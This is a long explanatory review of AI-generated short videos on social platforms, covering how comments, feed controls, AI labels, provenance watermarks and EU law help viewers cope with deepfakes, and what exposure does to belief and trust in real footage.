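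A few comments aren't enough to judge whether a video is real. When four or more people gave reasoned verdicts on a post, the majority was right 85% of the time, compared with 45% when only three did. The groups are small (27 and 20 posts), but the pattern makes sense, because if most commenters tend to say "AI", two of them can easily outvote the third on a real clip.

Discussion also seems to preserve good evidence. Since February 2026 the forum's software has published short summaries of the arguments in threads, and 20.6% of these mention a traced source, compared with 3.9% of single comments. Some of this difference is expected, since a thread has many comments and only one of them needs to link to a source. But arguments from plausibility are hardly more common in the summaries than in single comments, so the number of comments probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

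In an ordinary comment section, commenters don't have to give reasons, and no software collects their answers. Video makers can fill the section with praise from fake accounts. A Reddit user quoted by Li and Banks found the same bot comment under two videos, where thousands of likes had pushed it to the top.

### Whether viewers see the same comments

A warning in the comments helps only the people who see it. TikTok decides the order of the comments and doesn't let users sort them by date or popularity. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, tested whether that order depends on the viewer.

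The researchers trained artificial accounts by searching for five left-leaning or five right-leaning channels and watching ten videos from each, every day for at least three days. They kept the 17 accounts whose feeds clearly leaned the intended way, nine left and eight right, and added five new accounts with no history. In April 2025 they used all 22 accounts to open the same 65 videos about the 2024 American election. The videos came from politically neutral channels and had drawn comments from both sides.

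In their main analysis, Yan and Wu compared the first ten comments each account saw and found that they were almost the same. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two sets are identical and 1 when they share nothing. Two lists of ten that differ by one comment have a distance of 0.18. The average for every video was below 0.08, so most pairs of accounts must have seen the same ten comments.

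The order varied more. For each video the researchers counted how many changes would turn one account's list into another's, then ranked all the pairs of accounts from most alike to least alike. They summarised the result as

R = (average rank of pairs from different groups − average rank of pairs from the same group) ÷ (N(N − 1)/4)

where N is the number of accounts. An R near 0 means that left-leaning and right-leaning accounts differ no more from each other than accounts on the same side do. An R of 1 means that every pair from opposite sides differs more than any pair from the same side. The typical video had an R close to 0, but more than a quarter had one above 0.25.

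The order of comments differed most between the left and right accounts on videos where one side dominated the comments. For both groups, the order differed more from what the new accounts saw when a video had many comments and a few of them had most of the likes.

It is much less certain that TikTok moves comments up when the viewer is likely to agree with them. Only five videos had both strong reordering and enough comments from each side to test this, and all five came from the broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments higher up. The results for left-leaning comments went in both directions.

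This is mildly reassuring for fabricated videos, because a link to the original footage that reaches one viewer's top ten comments will probably be in most other viewers' top ten too. But one viewer may see it first and another ninth, and many viewers read only a comment or two. The audit didn't look at comments about authenticity, and its videos were about five months old. The order may be less stable in the first hours after a video is posted, when a warning would be most useful. Other apps may also personalise comments more. Yan and Wu cite work describing how Kuaishou personalises the order of comments and tries to increase the time people spend reading them.

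### Pressing "Not interested"

The remaining defences are meant to change which videos the feed shows next, and viewers can use most of them without knowing whether a clip is real. TikTok's "Not interested" button is the most direct, but viewers have to open the share menu or long-press the video to find it.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran their tests in the mobile app, using cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. They trained an account by searching for a topic, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every clip on that topic among the next 200 in the feed. They copied the account's recorded activity to new accounts, which gave them several accounts with the same history. This let them make each copy behave differently and see what changed.

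In the first test, two copies of a cooking account kept watching cooking clips, two skipped them within two seconds, and two watched them and then pressed "Not interested". Each pair received 400 clips in total.

| Behaviour | Cooking clips in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically no different from that of accounts with no trained interest. The button worked even though these accounts had watched the clips first, so someone who realises at the end of a video that it was fake can still press it to some effect.

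The team then ran five experiments on each subject. Some accounts rejected the subject for 200 clips, by skipping or pressing the button, and then went back to watching it. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such an account then received significantly more clips on the subject than an identical account that kept rejecting them.

| Subject | Button reduced clips more than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after the button |
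|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

This seems to contradict the Reddit users who pressed the button hundreds of times in vain. Each account in the cooking test needed only nine or ten presses over 200 clips, but it pressed the button on every cooking clip that the researchers' software recognised and had only a short history to overcome. Real people are less consistent, pressing it when they are annoyed but still watching when they are tired. They may also expect the subject to disappear, and even 4.75% is about one clip in 21. Kaplan and colleagues accept that the button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint its users.

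Another problem is that AI-generated clips can be about many subjects, such as cats, floods, doctors or arrests. A viewer who rejects a fake puppy rescue may see fewer puppy videos, including real ones, and just as many fake floods. The audit didn't test this, so its percentages show how well the button can work on a clear subject like cooking, but not how well it would work on fabricated video.

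### Asking for less AI

In November 2025, TikTok announced a setting that lets users ask to "see less" AI content, after a similar move by Pinterest, according to Engadget's *TikTok will let users tone down the amount of AI content*. The setting is a slider beside those for subjects such as dance and sport. Users need to visit the menu only once, which is far less work than judging clips one at a time.

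TechRepublic's *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed* (2025) points out that TikTok's slider reduces AI content without removing it. The slider can act only on clips that TikTok knows are AI-generated. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* notes that creators forget to label their clips and that labels can disappear when someone downloads a video and uploads it again. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit in which platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. The slider may therefore work better on honest creators' cartoons than on unlabelled fakes. Viewers who believe it has dealt with the fakes could then find the remaining ones more convincing.

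Other apps offer less. *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* (Egbon, November 2026) reported that some sites have filters while others require dedicated effort from the user. YouTube is among the less helpful ones. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) suggests paying for YouTube Premium to avoid AI-generated adverts, or spending less time on Shorts, but neither would change which Shorts appear.

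### Scrolling on or leaving

Scrolling past a doubtful clip is the easiest defence. In the cooking test it roughly halved the number of similar clips, and it avoids leaving a comment, which might raise the clip's score. But the artificial accounts scrolled past within two seconds, and people in the laboratory tests usually took longer than that to judge a clip. Staying to check adds watch time, so it makes sense to press "Not interested" afterwards.

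Skipping a video also leaves open whether it is real. Someone who sees two seconds of a minister shouting at a crowd may remember the shouting without deciding whether it happened.

Leaving the app altogether works better, but viewers also lose everything genuine on it. Some of the Reddit users had cancelled subscriptions or were considering returning to cable television. People who leave can still receive a fabricated video in the family chat, where a relative's name makes it look more trustworthy than a stranger's would.

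### The belief that other people are easier to fool

These checks take effort, and people make that effort only if they think they might be fooled. The third-person effect is the belief that media influence other people more than oneself. The Sora users who worried about "Facebook moms" expressed this belief, though other users in nearby comments had just forgotten they were watching AI.

Researchers usually measure it as a gap:

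third-person gap = rated influence on others − rated influence on oneself

Two people can have the same gap between their ratings of others and of themselves, but very different reasons to be careful. On a seven-point scale, someone who rates others 5 and themselves 1 has a gap of 4 and sees almost no personal risk. Someone who rates others 7 and themselves 3 has the same gap but sees some personal risk.

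In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that respondents recognised that it easily influences them too. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study in three countries, found that participants admitted AI content could fool them but still thought others were more vulnerable.

In Fu and Li's survey, people who thought the influence on themselves or others was stronger reported more corrective action, which usually means things like challenging a false post or warning someone about it. This belief had no significant link with restrictive action, such as supporting limits on what people may post. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, so they don't show that the belief causes people to act, or that people who say they correct falsehoods actually do.

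Concern for others can also lead viewers to overlook their own risk. A daughter who thinks her mother is the one at risk may check what her mother forwards but not what she watches herself. She may also be overrating her own skill at detection, as people did on average when Xue and colleagues asked them to rank themselves. Correcting a parent isn't easy either, as one of the four viewers LeeYouk interviewed found after their parent had shared fabricated footage.

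Viewers can't check every clip, since spending 30 seconds checking each 20-second clip would turn an hour of scrolling into two and a half. Participants in the three-country study also said their vigilance was fragile and took effort. Viewers therefore have to choose which clips to check, and they will tend to choose the kinds they already associate with deception.

That choice can go wrong even without any feeling of superiority. PsyPost's *young people underestimate their exposure to misinformation new research shows* describes focus groups with 37 pupils aged 11 to 14, who tended to think that misinformation meant world events and scams, and therefore believed they saw little of it. One explained that their Instagram was "just kind of like life", but a generated video of a puppy rescue would also fit that description.

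## Labels and other signals of where a video came from

Viewers can't check every clip themselves, but a platform can show a notice, called an AI label, on videos made with AI. The creator can apply this label, or the platform can apply it after reading a provenance signal in the file. The video generator adds this signal as machine-readable metadata or an invisible watermark. If the signal is lost before the platform reads it, viewers may see the clip without a label, as they would a real recording.

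### From the generator to the screen

Video generators can mark the files they produce in several ways. The simplest is plain metadata, a short note stored alongside the pictures, which anyone can delete. Content Credentials, an industry standard also known as C2PA, add a digital signature to the note so that other software can check who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it. LeeYouk points out that the signature can confirm the file's history but not that the event shown took place.

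An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the picture itself. It can survive when the metadata is gone, although heavy manipulation can damage it. Only matching software can read it. Some generators also put a visible logo in a corner, which the video's maker can crop out.

The clip then passes through several stages, and the information can disappear at each of them.

| Stage | What should happen | How the information gets lost |
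|---|---|---|
| Generation | The generator writes a signal into the file | It writes none, or adds only a visible logo |
| Editing | The signal carries over to the edited file | The editing program drops the metadata, or the maker records the screen instead |
| Upload | The platform finds the signal | The platform doesn't look for that signal, or misses it |
| Display | A label appears on the clip | The label appears only in the description |
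| Download and reposting | The signal stays in the copy | The first platform has stripped it, so the next one finds nothing |

In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen followed files along most of this route. On 21 September 2026, they asked ten popular AI tools for a photorealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool made both, so they got nine images and eight videos. OpenAI's video came from Sora 2, three days before the company was due to end the API.

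At the first stage, 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal, and the two from Luma had only a visible watermark. But for six of the eight videos, the only machine-readable signal the team could detect was metadata, signed or unsigned. Only the video from Google's Gemini also had SynthID.

The researchers posted the unedited files from an empty account and checked 24 hours later which ones the platforms had labelled. They posted only the videos to YouTube.

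| Platform | All files labelled | Videos labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 6 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 6 of 8 |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 3 of 8 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) | 20 of 32 |

The 61% includes seven uploads of the Luma files, which had no machine-readable signal. Without them, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%, which is still a poor result for a test in which nobody had tried to hide the videos' origin.

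The results depended heavily on which tool had made the file. All seven uploads from Gemini received a label, compared with one of seven from Kling, a Chinese generator. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, both of which carried that metadata. X labelled both OpenAI files but none of the files from Adobe or CapCut. YouTube labelled the Luma video, perhaps because it also has an internal detection system that doesn't depend on metadata. The uploads came from one account on one day, so any single miss could be due to chance, but 18 misses among 52 marked files are hard to attribute to chance alone.

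The team then downloaded the posts. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. So when someone saves such a clip and posts it elsewhere, the next platform often has no signal it can read, even if the person didn't try to remove any. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote a new signal into the files it had labelled, though YouTube did so for some.

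### What the label looks like

Platforms also ask creators to label their own clips. TikTok requires a label on realistic scenes or people that are generated or significantly edited, and YouTube and Instagram have similar rules for photorealistic video. X offers a label but doesn't require it.

All of TikTok's and X's labels appear on the post itself. Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs only in the description, one or two taps away, where someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to look. TikTok's wording also shows whether the creator or the platform applied the label. This helps because a creator's disclosure and a platform's detection can be wrong for different reasons.

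YouTube introduced its internal detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove a label that this system applied, but not one based on a more reliable signal. This lets them remove labels wrongly applied to real footage, but also accurate labels on fabricated videos.

### How many deepfakes had a label

A test with fresh, unedited files shows how labelling works in good conditions. To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms with new accounts in late August 2026. They used fifteen keywords, such as "war", "storm", "migrants" and "trump", for subjects on which large platforms are expected to manage risks under EU law, and five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", for AI itself. After removing duplicates and older posts, they had 10,722 images and videos.

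Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They counted a post as a deepfake if it realistically imitated a genuine recording of something that exists or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic. They judged each post as a viewer with little digital experience would after watching it once at normal speed. Two or three people coded each post. Pairs of coders agreed on whether a post was a deepfake about 84% of the time before they settled their disagreements by discussion.

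The coders found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk keywords. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, had a label from the platform's own labelling system, applied by either the creator or the platform. The material they came across included fabricated war footage and deepfake segments hidden inside longer compilations. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few of them must have been viewed many millions of times.

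The 33% is uncertain because it is based on only 43 posts, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 20% to 48%. The rates for single platforms were between 20% and 50%, but each is based on too few deepfakes to rank the platforms. The overall 33% is still higher than the 16.5% in Science Feedback's October 2025 sample of AI-generated misinformation, though the two samples differ in much more than their date.

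The coders counted a post as generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so the 33% rate covers only fakes that an expert could spot. The rate for more convincing fakes could be higher or lower. Five posts without clear signs had an AI label, so platforms can sometimes identify a clip that experts can't. Labels are most useful in those cases.

The larger dataset shows how many posts of any kind had a label.

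| Platform | Labelled, risk keywords | Labelled, AI keywords | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |

These are shares of all posts, including real ones, so X's 1% could mean that it misses more AI content or that its search results contained less of it. The gap between the keyword columns is easier to interpret, because people who write "madewithai" under a clip have already disclosed that it is AI-made and have little reason to avoid the label. People who post a fake bombing under "war" are less likely to disclose that it is fake.

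Visible marks in the picture added little information. Of the 141 posts that the coders thought came from generative AI or 3D software, 31 had a visible mark, and in 14 of those it was just a small Gemini symbol in the corner. Most of the 31 also had a label or a mention of AI in the caption.

Platforms can also remove deepfakes or restrict who sees them. Two to four weeks after the audit's search, three of the deepfakes on TikTok and one on Instagram had disappeared, and X had put age restrictions on four sexual ones. The audit could not count fakes that platforms had removed before the search.

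### Earlier audits

In mid-2025, labelling depended mostly on creators. Stanusch and colleagues examined search results that June and found some form of disclosure, including hashtags, on about half of the AI content on TikTok and less than a quarter on Instagram. In their later study of accounts that mass-produce AI clips, creators had labelled about 30% of the posts and TikTok about 1%. By August 2026, creators had added only about 40% of the labels on the two platforms where Rijsbosch and colleagues could identify who added them.

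Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, collected more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with AI-related hashtags. TikTok failed to label many videos covered by its own rules. YouTube applied labels more often, but it frequently labelled videos that didn't meet its criteria and put most labels where viewers wouldn't notice them. The number of labels can therefore overstate how well a platform labels videos.

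A closer comparison is an upload test that Mantzarlis published on the news site Indicator in 2026, using files from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube labelled roughly half of the files, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. Some of the increase to Instagram's 82% in September is probably real improvement, but the later test used a different and wider set of tools.

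### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that put a generator on the EU market, to make sure that its output carries machine-readable marks. Deployers, the people or organisations that use the generator, must visibly disclose a deepfake by the time a viewer first sees it, and they can't rely on the machine-readable marks to do this.

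Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The September upload test fell within this grace period. The remaining generators may start marking their output when the period ends, but most of the failures in the test involved files that already had marks. Clips from before 2 August don't need labels. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

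The duty to disclose doesn't apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which is a large exemption for feeds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give deepfakes that individuals post on social media as an example. A teenager who fakes a flood as a prank therefore doesn't have to disclose it. A person who regularly earns money from the activity loses the exemption, so someone who makes fake rescue videos for advertising income must disclose them. The generator's provider has to mark the file whether or not the exemption applies.

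A deepfake has to resemble "existing" persons, places or events, but the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, extend this to things that could plausibly exist. A generated video of a flood in an invented town would therefore probably count. Evident satire and fiction need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, but this lighter rule doesn't cover a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product.

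A platform that only shows other people's clips is not a deployer. The Commission "strongly encouraged" such companies to preserve marks and labels, but this is not binding. Their legal duties come from the Digital Services Act, under which platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to reduce those risks. However, the measures a platform takes "may include, where applicable" those on the list, so it has no direct obligation to label every deepfake.

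This provision is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers manipulated video made with any tool. But it probably would not cover an old, unaltered recording of a flood captioned with today's date.

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content require every type of AI-generated content to be labeled, including when it is distributed in any public online space. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) knew of no other country with nationwide rules this strict when they reviewed the rules of 40 social media platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, using data from April to June 2025.

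### What viewers do with a warning

Even if a platform labelled every deepfake, viewers could still believe what they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. The fake version put another actor's face on the original. Some people first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

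The third experiment, in September 2024, used British participants and a different story, in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. An AI program generated the fake video from a three-minute recording of the actor talking about something else. The table gives the share of people who believed the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment and video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Control |
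|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: official, fake | – | – | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2: official, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 2: official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% | – |
| 3: influencer, fake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% | – |
| 3: influencer, real | 83.3% | – | 78.9% | – |

In the third experiment, the warning cut the share of people who relied on the fake confession from 87.5% to 56%. That is a substantial effect for one sentence, but most people who read the warning still relied on the confession.

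Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this. Among people who read a warning and agreed that the video was fake, 54% in the first experiment, 45% in the second and 50% in the third still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. In the first experiment, people who were warned also thought the official less suitable for public office than the control group did.

Many participants seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 30 people in the third experiment who read the warning and accepted that the video was fake, 24 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. Viewers who judge videos this way may ignore a warning on a clip that has no defects.

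The general reminder made people less willing to find the official guilty, even when the video was real, though it didn't make them more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders for this reason. Specific warnings can also mislead people if they are wrong. In the second experiment, people who read one before the real video leaned towards thinking it was fake.

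The strongest reason to doubt these figures is that the official was fictional. Participants knew him only from a short introduction and the video. When asked whether he was guilty, some may have answered as they would about a film character, who can be guilty in the story even though the events are staged. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although none of the written explanations suggested such confusion. With a real politician, people would have other knowledge and loyalties, which could make a warning more or less effective.

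The experiments also tested labels under more favorable conditions than a feed provides. Participants read a full sentence and an explanation before the video began, and the analysis excluded anyone who failed a question about the video's content. In a feed, the label is a few small words shown while the clip is already playing. Those words also tend to indicate only that AI was used. A viewer who sees "AI info" on a clip of a confession can't tell from the label whether the person confessed and an editor cleaned up the picture, or whether nobody confessed.

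### What a missing label suggests

Labels on some clips can change how people judge the others. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, summarised by LeeYouk, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated images, as intended. But participants treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, so they also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled generated ones.

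A missing label is weak evidence that a clip is real. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips in a feed are generated, and the platform labels a third of them and labels no real clips by mistake. About 133 generated clips remain among the 933 without a label, so an unlabelled clip has a 14% chance of being generated, compared with 20% for a clip picked at random. If 590 of the 1,000 are generated, the chance falls only from 59% to 49%. Viewers who treat unlabelled clips as safe would be relying too much on the platform's labelling, and this would benefit fakes whose makers removed the signals of where they came from.

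Labels that make viewers doubt true claims put honest creators at a disadvantage. A doctor who explains a real treatment with a generated animation and labels it as the rules require may persuade fewer viewers than one who leaves the label off.

LeeYouk interviewed a creator who had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout and hadn't disclosed it, partly for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. The creator would then lose reach as well as goodwill. Some evidence supports this fear. Across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite two studies in which engagement could fall when content carried an AI label.

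On TikTok, however, Kuipers found that labelled videos had a higher median view count than unlabelled ones. This suggests that labelling doesn't always reduce a video's audience, though it doesn't show that labels attract viewers, since creators who label may differ in other ways. AI may be the whole appeal of a talking-cat video, but a label would ruin a fake eyewitness video because viewers have to believe it is real.

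### The case for labelling anyway

Labels can still help. Rijsbosch and colleagues list several user studies in which labels helped people recognise generated content or resist misinformation, and in one, people said they wanted all AI-generated content on social media to be labelled. Clark and Lewandowsky's results support a more modest version of this claim, since specific warnings considerably reduced the influence of the fake confessions.

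A label's effect depends on its wording. Wittenberg and colleagues, whose work LeeYouk reviews, compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. The plain AI label did little to change people's stated intention to engage, while the warning, alone or combined with the AI label, was better suited to discouraging them from sharing misinformation. A platform can apply AI labels automatically when it finds a signal of a post's origin, but someone has to judge the content before adding a warning, which takes longer and invites disputes.

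A label that half the audience overlooks can still help a filter such as TikTok's setting for reducing AI content. Clark and Lewandowsky think platforms should consider removing videos such as a fabricated confession or a fake bombing, as well as labelling them, because a labelled fake continues to do harm.

### Crediting the tools and the maker

LeeYouk's November 2026 proposal starts from a different complaint, that a yes-or-no label treats a colour correction and an invented airstrike alike. In the prototype, called Unspectacular Feed, a creator credits the AI techniques used in a post and can add the tool, the purpose, the original image and a summary of the instructions. The creator can also mark the altered areas, which viewers can blur. A detector checks for undisclosed AI, and each profile shows how often that person has used AI and disclosed it. This is meant to make a good record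 worth having, so that honesty brings a reward instead of only a penalty. The credits supplement AI labels and detection.

LeeYouk tested the system on still images about the conflict between the United States and Iran, with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Fourteen viewers said the information helped them decide how far to trust an image, and several noticed small edits they would otherwise have missed. Viewers still doubted AI-generated pictures that came with good disclosures. On a five-point scale, they rated the credibility of a fully generated example at 1.53 on average, a partly generated one at 2.33 and one without AI at 4.27, though the pictures also differed in other ways.

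The creators had more trouble. When all 15 described the same generated airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two "scene extension", two "visual enhancement", one "public-figure simulation" and one "audio cleanup", though the picture was silent. For another image, LeeYouk had supplied no original source, but nine creators attached one anyway, and three added links to AI conversations from other tasks. The creators had no motive to deceive, so detailed credits can evidently be wrong even without any intent to mislead.

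The detector could correct only some of this. In LeeYouk's evaluation it caught 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of edited ones, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of real images. The viewers saw only AI images that the detector had caught, so the study doesn't show how they would react to its mistakes.

The other difficulty is the effort that crediting takes. The median creator spent about 17 minutes in the app, including time to look around, to publish three posts. Seven of the 15 creators found the crediting time-consuming, although 11 thought that the effort added credibility. A news illustrator might accept the extra work, but an account that posts a dozen generated clips a day would not, and someone faking a war video has good reason to lie on the form or use an app without one. Short video would add problems that still images don't have, because an altered area moves from frame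 to frame and the viewer has about twenty seconds before the next clip begins.

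## What exposure does to the sense of what is real

A fabricated clip, labelled or not, can change what viewers believe long after they see it. Someone who sees a generated video of a wild bear sitting still while a toddler strokes it may believe that it happened. They may forget the clip but keep a vague idea that bears are gentle around children. Or they may spot the fake and, a week later, dismiss a neighbour's genuine video of a bear in the street as AI-generated.

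Exposure can therefore make people believe that a particular false event happened, mislead them about what is common or possible, or make them distrust real footage. Avoiding one of these errors doesn't protect against the others. For example, a viewer who assumes every video is fake won't believe the fabricated one of the toddler and the bear, but will also ignore a warning about a real bear.

### Believing in a false event

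Pictures contain more sensory detail than words do, and people use this detail as a shortcut for judging whether something is true to life. *Beyond Credibility* calls this the realism heuristic.

The shortcut probably works best when viewers already expect the event. In March 2026, days after the first Israeli and American strikes on Iran, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes it as one of hundreds of AI-generated videos that flooded X during the conflict. Araud knew the region well, but his expertise may not have helped much because Iranian retaliation was reasonable to expect.

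Generated pictures can also distort memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people a set of photographs, gave them an unrelated task, and then showed them either the same photographs again or versions that AI had edited, animated or both. People who saw videos made from edited photographs reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were somewhat more confident in them. But these were memories of photographs seen earlier in the same session, and memories of a public event that someone has read about for years may be harder to change.

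It is less clear that video deceives people better than other formats. PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio* summarises experiments with 5,750 Americans, in which fabricated videos of public officials were no more convincing than the same falsehoods in text or audio. An Irish experiment described by PsyPost presented invented stories about politicians as text, audio or video and asked people whether they remembered the events. Video had no clear advantage over plain text. But both studies showed every participant a false story. In a feed, a falsehood reaches only the people who keep watching, and more of them will stay for a video of a burning city than for a written sentence about one.

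A fake video can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers don't believe it. Hameleers and three colleagues tested this in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, and published the results in March 2026 as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), some participants saw an altered video in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Dutch participants saw a fake video of a moderate politician giving an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found both videos much less believable than genuine ones but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them. A fact-check made the videos even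 less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

This is similar to the continued influence that Clark and Lewandowsky found after warnings, but here the damage largely faded by the end of the week. It might last longer in a feed that supplies a new fake every few days. A subtler fake could also deceive more people initially, because these statements were wildly out of character and voice actors read them.

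### A wrong picture of what is common or possible

Someone can be sceptical of each clip and still absorb a general idea from hundreds of them. Two older theories suggest how.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a claim more believable after encountering it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino discovered it in 1977 by asking students to rate plausible trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false, while ratings of new statements hardly changed. The usual explanation is that people process familiar statements more easily and mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

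The main criticism is that most of the evidence comes from trivia that participants neither knew nor cared about, often rated after only a short delay. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) followed more than 500 people for up to a month. Repeated statements received an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the gap shrank as the delay grew. A rise of about 0.4 points in the rating of an obscure fact doesn't show that someone would change a belief they act on.

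Repetition also had less effect than expected in the experiment with the altered political videos. Petrova reports that Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her but didn't find it any more believable. The speech may have been too obviously absurd for familiarity to make it more believable. A clip of a dog pulling a child out of a pond is much less absurd, and a viewer who likes such clips may see dozens of versions of it.

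Cultivation theory concerns the effect of everything a person watches, rather than of single claims. Gerbner and Gross proposed in 1976 that people who watch a lot of television come to think the world resembles what they see on it. Television at the time was full of police officers and criminals. When the researchers asked people whether 1% or 5% of working men had jobs in law enforcement, heavy viewers were more likely to choose 5%. Heavy viewers also gave higher estimates of their own chance of encountering violence.

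Critics replied that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in other ways. They may be poorer, or live in neighbourhoods where fear of crime is reasonable. In 1980 Hirsch reanalysed national survey data, controlling for several such differences at once, and most of the link disappeared. Later studies have continued to find a small link. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan put the average correlation at about 0.11, which means viewing accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's answers.

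Short-video feeds could strengthen or weaken this effect. Viewers know that a police drama is fiction, while a fabricated video presents itself as a record of something that happened. A ranking system can also fill most of an evening with one subject, as the gaming accounts in the audit by Baumann and colleagues showed. But Gerbner and Gross assumed that television gave everyone much the same stories, whereas a feed gives each viewer a different set. If feeds do change people's picture of the world, they may change it in a different direction for each viewer, and an average across all users could then show no effect.

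Direct evidence that generated clips change general beliefs is thin compared with these decades of work on trivia and television. The experiments described here measured belief in particular events, memories of photographs, opinions of politicians and trust in later clips. None measured what viewers thought about how wild animals behave, what a historical street looked like, whether a foreign city was safe or which remedies work. In the closest result, Americans did not become more sympathetic to the Capitol riot after watching the fake Pelosi speech.

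In a simple test, researchers could show one group thirty generated clips of friendly wild animals and another group thirty recorded ones, then ask both groups a week later how close it is safe to stand to a bear. A third group could watch the generated clips with labels, to test whether knowing that a clip is fake stops it from changing what viewers believe about wild animals. Researchers should probably test health videos first, because health was the main subject of the AI-generated misinformation that Science Feedback found on TikTok.

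### Losing trust in real footage

The effect on trust has more direct evidence. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reported an MIT experiment at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The researchers divided 100 people into two groups. One first watched AI-generated videos, and the researchers told them so. The other first watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people.

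The group that had started with AI clips doubted the later videos more and felt less confident in their judgements. They also reported more disruption to their sense of what was real and a weaker feeling of social connection. The extra doubt was misplaced, since all the later videos were authentic, and it arose even though the AI clips had been labelled as AI-generated.

The published summary gives the direction of these four differences but not their size. If each group had 50 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and would usually have missed a much smaller one. The differences found in small experiments also tend to be larger than the true ones. The work appeared among the conference's extended abstracts, which are shorter than its full papers and often report early-stage research.

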